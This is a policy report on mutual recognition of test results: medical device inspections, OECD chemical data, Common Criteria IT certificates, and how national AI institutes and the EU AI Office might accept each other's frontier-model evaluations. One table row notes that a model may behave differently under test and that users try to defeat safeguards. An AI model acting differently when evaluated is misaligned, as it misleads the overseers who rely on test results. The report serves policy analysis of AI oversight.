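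FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000), a draft the FDA worked on with the European Commission, describes how the annex was meant to connect the two systems. A manufacturer in Germany would hire a European assessor to inspect its factory against the FDA's rules. For selected products, the assessor would also review the 510(k) application and send a report to the FDA, which would issue the final clearance. An American manufacturer would hire an American assessor to test its device against EU law. The assessor's report would go to a European notified body, which would check it and issue the certificate.

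National authorities would propose assessors, with evidence that each knew the other side's laws and technical standards. The importing side would then check matters such as conflicts of interest and accept or reject each assessor. The two sides planned to hold seminars, training and joint audits before any assessor could work alone. In a joint audit, an assessor and a regulator would examine the same factory.

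Progress was slow. The three-year transition began in December 1998, and in June 2000 the two sides were still exchanging drafts of the overview plan. The FDA had mostly minor objections to the seventh version. It wanted to add consumer representatives to the stakeholder meetings and would not guarantee twelve weeks' notice of training sessions. It also promised to carry out the plan only "subject, of course, to availability of resources".

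By December 2001, when the transition should have ended, neither side was ready to list a single assessor. The joint committee added 24 months. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), written jointly with the Commission and the US standards agency NIST, records what happened in the following year:

- The FDA confirmed that one British assessor, SGS Yarsley, and one German assessor, TÜV Product Service, met its criteria.
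- Its staff carried out six joint audits with European assessors, and SGS Yarsley inspected two manufacturers on its own.
- A training course in London drew one auditor from a European assessor and two officials.
- In September, nearly four years after the agreement took effect, FDA staff were in Brussels discussing what the Europeans would require of American assessors.

The annex could start only once each side had a "substantial number" of assessors on its list. Years later, when the EU suggested closer cooperation on devices during trade talks with Washington, the Commission still described the two systems as divergent and said companies faced double controls, according to Medtech Insight's *EU And US Could Do More Together In Areas Of Medtech Approvals*.

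### Why devices were harder

One problem was that the FDA would have handed public work to private firms. In TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), consumer groups on both sides of the Atlantic called it "unacceptable" to shift regulators' duties to private entities in another country. A company that pays its own assessor can also switch to another. Defenders of the annex could answer that the FDA kept the final decision on each product and had already begun a pilot program for outside review in the United States. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, European assessors would join that program.

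Keeping the final decision also reduced the possible savings. An American manufacturer would have paid an American assessor and still needed a European notified body to read the report and issue the certificate. Many companies may have decided they might as well hire the notified body from the start.

Each European assessor had to learn a foreign legal system, and regulators had to train and observe it, before either could expect any return. The FDA at first wanted each assessor to pledge three auditors for training before it could take part, but later dropped this demand, according to Clinica's *FDA reduces training requirements for European CABs under new written procedures*.

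The idea also had less support inside the FDA than the agency's signature suggests. Clinica's *FDA summoned over failed mutual recognition agreement (MRA) talks* reported that the White House ordered the agency to salvage the device negotiations after a week of talks had achieved little. Political pressure could get the agreement signed, but carrying it out still required auditors and a budget to train them, which that pressure could not provide.

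### Which conditions the medicines annex met

The five provisional conditions for recognition give a way to compare the two annexes.

| Condition | Medicines annex, revised in 2017 | Device annex of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| The result has a legal use | A foreign report can replace a routine inspection | Reports would have supported a clearance or certificate, but neither side had listed an assessor by the 2001 deadline |
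| Testers get comparable results | Manufacturing standards were already close, and inspectorates follow their own procedures | Assessors had to learn and apply the importing side's rules |
| Testers can see the evidence | Authorities exchange full reports, including trade secrets | The manufacturer hired the assessor and gave it access |
| Results stay valid | Regular audits of inspectorates, with a right to suspend | An alert system for dangerous products was still in preparation in 2002 |
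| Gains exceed costs | Fewer duplicate visits and batch tests | Training and joint audits came first, and a second body still had to read the report |

For devices, the missing conditions seem to have been comparable results and a clear gain. Access to evidence was not the obstacle, since a manufacturer that wanted a certificate had every reason to open its files. Medicines inspectors also had less to agree on. They needed only to trust each other's description of a factory, while device assessors would also have helped decide whether a particular product could be sold.

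Two cases are too few to tell which difference was decisive. The medicines annex also failed in its first form, even though both sides used government inspectors and had fairly similar ideas of good manufacturing. It worked only after Congress changed the law and the FDA spent years observing European audits, and nobody made a comparable second attempt with the device annex. The order of events may have mattered, though. In 1998 the governments signed first and the technical staff had to build confidence afterward, whereas the inspectorates ran joint pilot projects and the FDA observed audits before ministers signed the 2017 text.

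### One audit for several regulators

Device regulators also drafted common guidance with manufacturers through the Global Harmonization Task Force. The 2000 plan relied on the task force's guidelines for auditing manufacturers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum later replaced the task force and took on the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which achieves part of what the 1998 annex attempted.

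The program became operational in 2017, with Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States as members, according to RAPS's *US, EU pledge to cooperate on UDI specifications*. The shared audit covers only the manufacturer's quality system. Each member reviews products separately, which avoids the hardest part of the device annex. Private organizations still do the auditing, but they answer to several regulators at once and do not clear products for sale. The EU did not join but said it would use the audit reports.

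In 1998 a European assessor had to learn the FDA's separate quality regulation. Common standards have since made a single audit easier. Companies in the EU and the US widely use ISO 13485, an international standard for quality systems, and RAPS's *EC cites regulatory controls for medical devices* reported that the FDA planned to move its rules toward it.

### When recognition ends

Mutual recognition can end even after it has worked. Under an agreement between Switzerland and the EU, Swiss companies sold medical devices in the EU much as EU companies did. The agreement stopped covering devices on 26 May 2021, when the EU's new Medical Device Regulation took effect. McCarty (2021), in *MDR compliance period kicks off with Swiss miss on mutual recognition agreement*, reported that the two sides had failed to agree on terms.

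Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as those from any other non-EU country. Almost five years later, in February 2026, the Council of the EU announced a decision to sign a broad package of agreements with Switzerland that may restore recognition, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026).

Consumer groups warned in 2001 that mutual recognition ties two countries' standards together and makes them harder to improve. In the Swiss case, the EU changed its rules and recognition ended. Institutes that recognize each other's AI tests would often have to choose between improving their methods and keeping recognition, because these methods change much faster than device law.

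### Britain's one-way recognition

Britain has gone further than most countries in accepting foreign medical device approvals, without an agreement that binds the other side. After it left the EU, it kept accepting CE-marked devices under time limits that the government repeatedly changed. More than 90 percent of the devices registered for use in Britain carry the mark, so ending recognition would have put hospital supplies at risk.

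The MHRA's earlier plan for using other countries' approvals, which the government has since replaced, proposed four comparable regulators, those of Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States. The amount of British review would depend on the device's risk and on how thoroughly the foreign regulator had examined it. Manufacturers would only need to register the simplest devices. For more complex ones they would submit a file that officials might consult only if something went wrong, and for others the review would include a shortened assessment.

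Software that uses AI for a medical purpose would always have had that shortened assessment, including a review of its training and test data. The MHRA excluded such software altogether if the FDA had cleared it through a 510(k). It also excluded any product that a comparable regulator had accepted because of another regulator's approval. Otherwise, several countries could accept a device on the basis of one weak review, with no second regulator ever examining it.

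The government's draft regulations of May 2026 narrow the list to Australia, Canada and the United States. Britain's approved bodies, the equivalent of notified bodies, would rely on foreign assessments, with different options for different levels of risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the government expects to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, and the reliance route should open in 2028. The MHRA had earlier aimed to open the route in 2027.

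The government handled CE marks separately. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that Britain would indefinitely accept devices that comply with current EU rules, with no British review before sale. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, of 1,056 consultation responses, 608 supported recognition for all the devices in question, 335 opposed it and 102 preferred a narrower version. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition, and the government's response records worries about safety oversight and accountability. Manufacturers must still register with the MHRA and report problems under British rules. Parliament has not yet passed the necessary legislation.

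Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, defended the decision as giving patients and the health service long-term certainty, in Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). The decision spares Britain the slow mutual assessment that delayed the 1998 annexes. But the EU does not recognize British approvals in return, and Britain accepts changes to EU device law that it has no vote on. A small AI institute that adopted a larger one's findings would be in much the same position.

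In April 2026 Britain's MHRA and the US FDA agreed to explore mutual recognition for medical devices, according to Reed Smith (2026).

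## Accepting laboratory results from abroad: chemicals and IT security

An AI institute reports how a product performed in a test, unlike a factory inspector, who describes a workplace. Governments have two older schemes for accepting foreign test results. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemicals since 1981. Another group of governments accepts each other's certificates for IT security products, such as firewalls and operating systems, under an arrangement of May 2000. The chemicals scheme has kept gaining members, but in 2014 the IT security group cut back what it recognizes.

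### How chemical data cross borders

Between 1969 and 1979, at least ten countries, including Japan, the United States and France, passed laws to control chemicals. The OECD began work in 1971 on individual substances such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new products were reaching the market every year, so its members turned to common methods for testing chemicals before sale, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

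This work led to a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). Suppose a company has a new pesticide tested in a German laboratory and wants to sell it in Japan and Brazil as well.

1. The laboratory follows the OECD Test Guidelines. Each one sets out a method for answering a particular question, such as whether a substance irritates the skin.
2. It also follows the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which cover how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study. Staff write the study plan in advance and keep the raw data, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what they did.
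3. A German government authority inspects the laboratory and audits some of its studies.
4. The Japanese and Brazilian authorities must accept the data.

Good laboratory practice gives a foreign regulator reason to believe that a laboratory did what it reported. It does not ensure that the method is scientifically sound, which the Test Guidelines address. According to the OECD, a US-led expert group based the 1981 principles on rules that the FDA published in 1976.

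The duty to accept data comes from a Decision of the OECD's governing council. Such Decisions are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. A further act in 1989 required members to inspect laboratories and audit studies. It also limited acceptance to data from countries with a monitoring authority, according to the Government of Canada.

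Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other OECD countries also visits each national monitoring program, and a working party of all the members discusses the findings. Building confidence this way takes less work than the FDA's approach in Europe, where it assessed more than two dozen inspectorates itself, because under MAD one visit serves every member. Between visits, a government with good reason to doubt a particular laboratory can ask the authority in the laboratory's country about it. Companies can tell the OECD's staff when a country rejects a study from abroad.

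A country that accepts the data can still ban the pesticide, because the Decision covers data used "for assessment purposes" and each government sets its own level of protection. Governments still do much of the assessment themselves. In the OECD's *Responses from the survey of governments and industry*, officials estimated that another country's assessment of an industrial chemical cuts the staff time needed for their own by 35 percent. For a new pesticide, a foreign report in the OECD's format saves about half of the roughly two person-years that a full review takes.

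MAD is only partly a bottom-up arrangement. Technical staff worked together for ten years before the council acted, and there is no world chemicals regulator. But the members already belonged to an organization that could bind them, and the OECD counts the binding acts among the reasons for the scheme's success. Countries outside the OECD can join under a procedure agreed in 1997 if they adopt the same methods and laboratory standards. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have joined the OECD's 38 members in this way.

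### What the chemicals scheme saves

The OECD estimates in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* that its chemical safety program saves governments and companies about EUR 309 million a year after costs. The estimate draws on four surveys of governments and industry in 2018.

Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the gross savings. Companies bring out 11 new ones a year on average, and tests for each cost about EUR 21.5 million, or EUR 236.5 million in all. They sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that without MAD, companies would have to repeat 35 percent of the tests in each of the other 2.5 regions:

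EUR 236.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 = EUR 206.9 million

Similar calculations give further savings of EUR 61 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and EUR 45 million for new industrial chemicals. Common formats for files and reports save only about EUR 4 million. Running the program costs about EUR 8 million.

The 35 percent is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from asking companies what would happen without MAD, which nobody can observe, and companies that pay for tests have an interest in the scheme. If regulators would have required only 10 percent of tests to be repeated, the saving on pesticides would fall to about EUR 59 million, which is still about seven times what the program costs. The OECD considers its figure conservative, since it implies that countries would accept 65 percent of data produced by unfamiliar methods. The calculation also leaves out medicines and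 the sales that companies lose while they wait.

Earlier estimates were EUR 90 million in 1998 and EUR 177 million in 2010. Some of the growth since then is because the 2019 study included biocides for the first time and assumed an extra half region for pesticides.

For AI, an equivalent calculation would have to start with the number of governments that require a test.

### How a firewall gets its certificate

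The Common Criteria are a shared framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Governments created them in the 1990s by combining the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" with European and Canadian standards. A vendor writes a "security target", which states what its product protects and how, and evaluators check whether the product meets it. The framework itself does not prescribe what a product must do, but customers can write a "protection profile", a set of requirements for a type of product, and vendors can base their targets on it.

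The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to do the evaluation. Officials of a national scheme review the laboratory's work and issue a certificate. The US scheme belongs to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). The National Security Agency (NSA) and the standards agency NIST founded NIAP in 1997, and the NSA later ran it largely alone. In 2006 the scheme had ten laboratories, and NIST reviewed each one every year.

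Each certificate carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which indicates how deeply the evaluators examined the product, so a firewall at EAL 4 is not necessarily safer than one at EAL 2. Of 186 products on a US list in 2007, 176 were at levels 2 to 4 and five were higher, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), members originally accepted each other's certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4, while higher-level certificates mostly counted only in the country that issued them. Some members issue certificates, and others, such as Cyprus, which joined in August 2025, only accept them (Common Criteria, *News and Events*). Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members follow one of its evaluations in a "shadow certification". Issuing members then reassess each other periodically.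 A member may still refuse a certificate when the product would protect classified information.

From July 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, and a certificate from another CCRA member met that requirement.

### Paperwork, cost and delay

In the mid-2000s, US officials estimated that an EAL 2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. They estimated that an EAL 4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. The US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Information Assurance* (2006) that vendors also needed about six months on average to prepare documents before testing could start.

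Vendors had often released a newer version of a product by the time the old one was certified. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the US list were not the current versions. A vendor could ask NIAP to check only what had changed since the last evaluation, but it had to join a separate program and submit a maintenance plan. Wesley Higaki of the security company Symantec wanted evaluators to start while a product was still in development, but NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, told Route Fifty that NIAP wanted to evaluate finished products.

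Critics doubted that the evaluations made anyone safer. Evaluators at the common levels concentrated on the vendor's documents on how it designed and built the product, and did not have to search the code for bugs. "You are testing the paperwork," said Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. That was a slight overstatement, since NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, with two to three fixes on average. But a vendor could drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and still get a certificate for the rest.

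Nobody had the data to settle the argument. GAO found that NIAP had never collected figures on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO recommended publishing summary numbers, which would not have exposed any single company. AI institutes that test under confidentiality agreements could make the same mistake of not collecting figures, and would then be unable to show foreign colleagues how good their tests are.

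Recognition also gave vendors little reason to choose a strict laboratory, because every member's certificate counted the same. Paller said some foreign laboratories were "making a fortune" because their evaluations were easier than American ones. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said that vendors were switching evaluators when they did not get what they wanted. Shapiro thought the remedy was a fully public evidence trail, including source code, so that customers could repeat an evaluation, but he conceded that this does not work well for proprietary software.

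Chemical companies pay their laboratories too, but those laboratories have less room to be lenient, because the Test Guideline fixes the method and government auditors can go through the raw data.

### The narrowing of 2014

In September 2012 the committee that manages the arrangement met in Paris and agreed that agencies, vendors and laboratories would jointly write "collaborative protection profiles" for types of product. According to the committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, the members all thought that this would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Without a common profile, each vendor had written its own security target, so two firewalls with the same assurance level could have been through quite different examinations.

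The committee also proposed to recognize certificates outside these profiles only up to EAL 2. Two nations objected, as did the testing laboratory atsec (2012), which pointed out that governments buy many products for which nobody was likely to write a profile. Under the proposal, a government that needed a deeper evaluation of such a product could no longer share the cost with other members. atsec also argued that a product may fit no profile simply because it is new, which applies directly to AI.

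The members adopted the change anyway, and it took effect on 8 September 2014. Under the new arrangement, they recognize evaluations that strictly follow a collaborative profile, and other evaluations up to EAL 2, with an optional check on how the vendor repairs flaws. Older certificates stayed valid, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's federal IT security agency.

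Vendors did move toward profiles. By atsec's later count, the share of evaluations that used one rose from about half in 2012 to nearly three-quarters, although this includes profiles that single governments wrote. The members got more comparable results, but they stopped recognizing the deeper evaluations that fell outside a collaborative profile.

### Where frontier models fit

| | Chemicals | IT security products | Frontier models |
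|---|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Effects of a substance on health and the environment | Security functions that the vendor claims, and how the vendor built them | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold |
| How fast it changes | The substance stays the same, and the methods change gradually | New versions often appear during an evaluation | Developers release new models within months and can change a model after release |
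| Is there an adversary? | No | Attackers look for flaws that the evaluators missed | Users try to defeat safeguards, and a model may behave differently under test |
| National security | Seldom an issue | The NSA runs the US scheme, and governments guard the deepest evaluations | Central to tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons |

With frontier models, as with chemicals, a country can accept another's test results and still make its own judgment about risk. Good laboratory practice may be the easiest part of the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system to apply to AI. An institute could check whether a foreign team had written its protocol before the run, saved the logs, and kept the tasks it used for tuning separate from those it reported. Its inspectors would not need to repeat the test or agree with the team's choice of tasks. Test Guidelines would be harder to copy. The OECD published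 about 45 new ones and revised 51 between 2008 and 2019, and it expects consensus to take longer as the science gets more complex and more countries take part.

In other respects frontier models are closer to IT products. A toxicity study describes a substance that will be the same next year, whereas an evaluator who fails to break into a firewall learns only that one team found no way in with the time and skill it had. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is limited in the same way, because better elicitation might raise it. The receiving institute therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried. Assurance levels were meant to convey something like this, but they measured effort largely by the documents and analysis required of evaluators.

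Collaborative profiles also depend on product types that stay recognizable for years. Common Criteria members can write a profile for disk-encryption devices because vendors have sold them for a long time. A frontier model's most worrying capabilities are likely to be new, and nobody will have agreed on a test for them yet.

National security would probably affect which AI results governments share. The NSA and its counterparts have recognized each other's routine IT security certificates for more than twenty years, so secrecy does not rule out recognition. But they have been much less willing to recognize the most demanding evaluations. AI institutes might likewise accept each other's general capability tests, while each government, perhaps with a few close allies, does its own testing of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

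## The national AI institutes and their legal powers

A foreign pesticide study or security certificate is useful because it replaces one that the receiving government would otherwise require. Most governments that test frontier models don't require a test that a foreign one could replace. The European Union does require testing, but its law puts that duty mainly on the company.

### How the institutes arose

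The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, to bring together its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan set one up in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the first wave.

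Other governments built on existing work or institutions. The EU began designing AI rules in 2021 and opened its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce them, so its testers work for a regulator. Singapore gave the role to an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre. In France, the national measurement laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint evaluation program in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and the government linked several existing bodies under the name INESIA in early 2025. South Korea and Canada opened institutes in November 2024, and Australia announced one a year later.

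The institutes' early budgets differed widely. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030 and the Canadian one had C$50 million, while the American institute had $10 million for the year and about a dozen staff.

Companies mostly welcomed the new bodies. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signers of a letter asking Congress to authorize the US institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. The companies might have been less eager if a bad test result could have kept a product off the market.

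Germany is the latest country to plan an institute. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create DE-AISI (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. The industry association Bitkom wants a narrow research body that leaves regulation to others, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to look at privacy, employment and healthcare as well. Wählisch thinks the more important choice is what happens after the institute finds a serious risk, particularly which authority can then order a company to act.

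### What each body can do

The table covers the ten members of the Network and Germany. For Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya, it lists the powers each body had when it started. Later national laws may have changed them.

| Jurisdiction and body | Mandate | Can it compel access to a model? | Do its findings feed a binding decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Tests and research on advanced models, advice to government | No | No |
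| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests for national security risks, guidance, voluntary standards | No, it works through voluntary agreements | No |
| EU: AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, the Commission can restrict a model and fine its provider |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Test methods, guidance and standards | No | No |
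| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Research on testing and safeguards | No | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Research, tests and support for policy | No, but the science ministry can demand information | Possibly, through the ministry |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research and tests | No | No |
| France: INESIA | Coordinates evaluation work by existing state bodies | No | Not directly, since the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models |
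| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Monitoring, tests and advice to regulators | No | Not directly, though regulators can use its advice |
| Kenya: no dedicated institute when it joined | Contributes researchers, tasks and translations to joint tests | No | No |
| Germany: DE-AISI (planned) | Analysis of the capabilities and risks of advanced models | Undecided | Undecided |

South Korea's legal powers come closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order corrections. The fine for ignoring an order is small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even so, Korean developers covered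 by the act must report their results, and they could include a foreign institute's report.

France and Germany are in an unusual position because they belong to the EU. France's institute has no power over companies that sell general-purpose models, and Germany's may never get any, but both can pass a worrying result to the AI Office, which does have such power.

### The contrast between London and Brussels

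The UK institute can test a model only if the company agrees. According to Wählisch, it cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for another test. The institute has to be careful how it criticizes a company whose cooperation it will need for future tests. Companies can mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether the institute thought the company's response was good enough.

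Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the government would need new legislation to change this. The companies' cooperation also depends partly on other governments. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British testers, but it dropped the request after 17 days.

British officials could use a US test result to advise ministers without needing an agreement or a law. The company whose model was tested could not use the result to satisfy a British requirement, because Britain does not require a test.

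The European Commission is in a different position. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines. It acts through the AI Office, which is one of its departments, and the Act sets out roughly these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information about the model.
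2. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider has followed the rules, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could do large-scale harm across the Union. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers use, or by other technical means, including access to source code.
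3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the rules, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. A provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

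The Act does not require the AI Office to test a model before release, and companies do not need its approval to launch one. In the invented case of the six-week release, the regulator could hold the model back until it had run its own test. The real Commission can step in when it sees a reason to, before or after release.

If Europe requires no official test before a model goes on the market, a foreign result cannot spare a company one, so companies that campaign against duplicate testing have less to gain from recognition. But recognition may also be easier to arrange. The FDA found it easiest to rely on European reports for routine surveillance of factories and hardest for inspections before approval, and the AI Office's powers look more like surveillance. The Office might accept a foreign institute's findings as a reason to leave a model alone, or to open an inquiry, while still making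 every decision itself.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Because the provider must do the testing, a foreign institute's result could be useful under the Act mainly as part of the provider's evidence that it has met this requirement.

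### The American arrangement

The US institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a directive, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", telling federal agencies to change their wording, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). CAISI probably became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of this directive. It is still part of the standards agency NIST.

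According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from countries the US regards as adversaries and helps industry write voluntary standards. In June 2026 it had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

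Another of CAISSI's duties is to represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American officials could read this as a reason to keep their test results from the AI Office, which might use them to support a case against a US company. They could also read it as a reason to share the results, since a European regulator that accepted them would have less need to run its own tests.

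The United States has also given an intelligence agency, the NSA, a role in assessing AI models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

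All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight that stops short of licensing. Officials finalized the framework in August 2026, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Foreign institutes could not inspect the tasks or scoring of a classified test, so they would find it hard to accept the results except by trusting the NSA.

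President Trump and the heads of several companies added a third, private element on 29 September with a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and give the auditors' reports to a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law. The signers have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

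If Congress wrote the accord into law, a foreign test result might finally have a legal use in the United States. But the requirement would concern an auditor the company pays, and a foreign government would be asked to trust that auditor more than any public institute. Consumer groups objected to private assessors of this kind in the 1998 device annex.

American public purchasing could give test results a legal use sooner. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI when federal agencies buy it through a program called USAi. The Common Criteria also gained much of their force through government purchasing. No comparable rule makes a foreign AI institute's evaluation count in federal purchasing, but officials could write one without a law regulating AI developers.

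Foreign governments would also want to know how free CAISSI is to report what it finds. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News about concerns over the center's independence. Political direction does not make a measurement wrong, but it does give foreign readers a reason to ask which results the center left out.

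### What EU law accepts from outside evaluators

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the authorities can allow a foreign assessment body to do the work of a European notified body. The foreign body must be established under the law of a non-EU country that has an agreement with the Union, and it must either meet the same requirements as a notified body, for instance on independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. In the Act's introductory text, the EU legislators also tell the Commission to actively explore mutual recognition agreements and pursue them with other countries.

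This is the closest EU law comes to a ready-made way of recognizing foreign AI assessments, but it does not cover frontier models. Notified bodies assess "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category covering specific uses such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Even in this category, companies check most of the listed uses themselves. An outside body is mainly needed for some biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and for products that already required one. General-purpose models do not go through this procedure, so there is no certificate for two governments to recognize.

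Article 39 could still matter indirectly. If the EU and another country negotiated an agreement on high-risk systems, their officials would have to agree on how to judge a foreign assessor's competence and what to do when one performs badly. They could later apply that experience to general-purpose models. But the Commission would need a new legal basis, or at least a new practice, to give a foreign institute's result a defined effect.

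The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a more direct opening. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signers can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

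Signers of the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. They also give the AI Office a report on the model, with the independent evaluators' reports where available.

A test by the UK institute or CAISI could plausibly fill that role, since the Code's criteria for evaluators are qualifications and independence. A company could then have one institute test its model and submit the report to the AI Office, without an agreement between the governments. The Office might still find the report inadequate. A short test of cyberattack skills, for example, might satisfy the Office on that risk but give it no evidence on biological weapons. The institute might also refuse to let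 the company share a report written for the institute's own ministers.

This would be reliance by way of the company's file, and next year's result would have to earn its place again.

The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Act requires these experts to be independent of AI providers, and government testers normally are. It is much less clear whether the Commission could appoint staff of a foreign government's institute, or whether that government would lend them. Even if both happened, appointing a few individual experts would fall well short of routinely accepting an institute's results.

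The law may also make it harder to share confidential evidence. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in countries with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, a power similar to the one Congress gave the FDA in 2012. The UK institute and CAISSI are not regulators, and it is unclear whether the Commission's lawyers would treat them as such for this purpose. If they did not, the Commission would find it harder to send its test logs to the UK institute than to receive the institute's.

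The EU could also align its methods with those of other countries without recognizing any results. The Act requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it encourages codes of practice. Before the Code was written, CSIS thought the Office might draw on the institutes' shared work if that work was mature enough.

### The Network

Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes there. According to CSIS, the Seoul Statement calls for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes and a common understanding of AI safety. It lists things members may do, such as coordinating research, sharing resources and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations, but sets no specific goals or mechanisms.

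In September 2024, before the first meeting, the US government named Kenya as the last initial member and left out Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul Statement. The other nine initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

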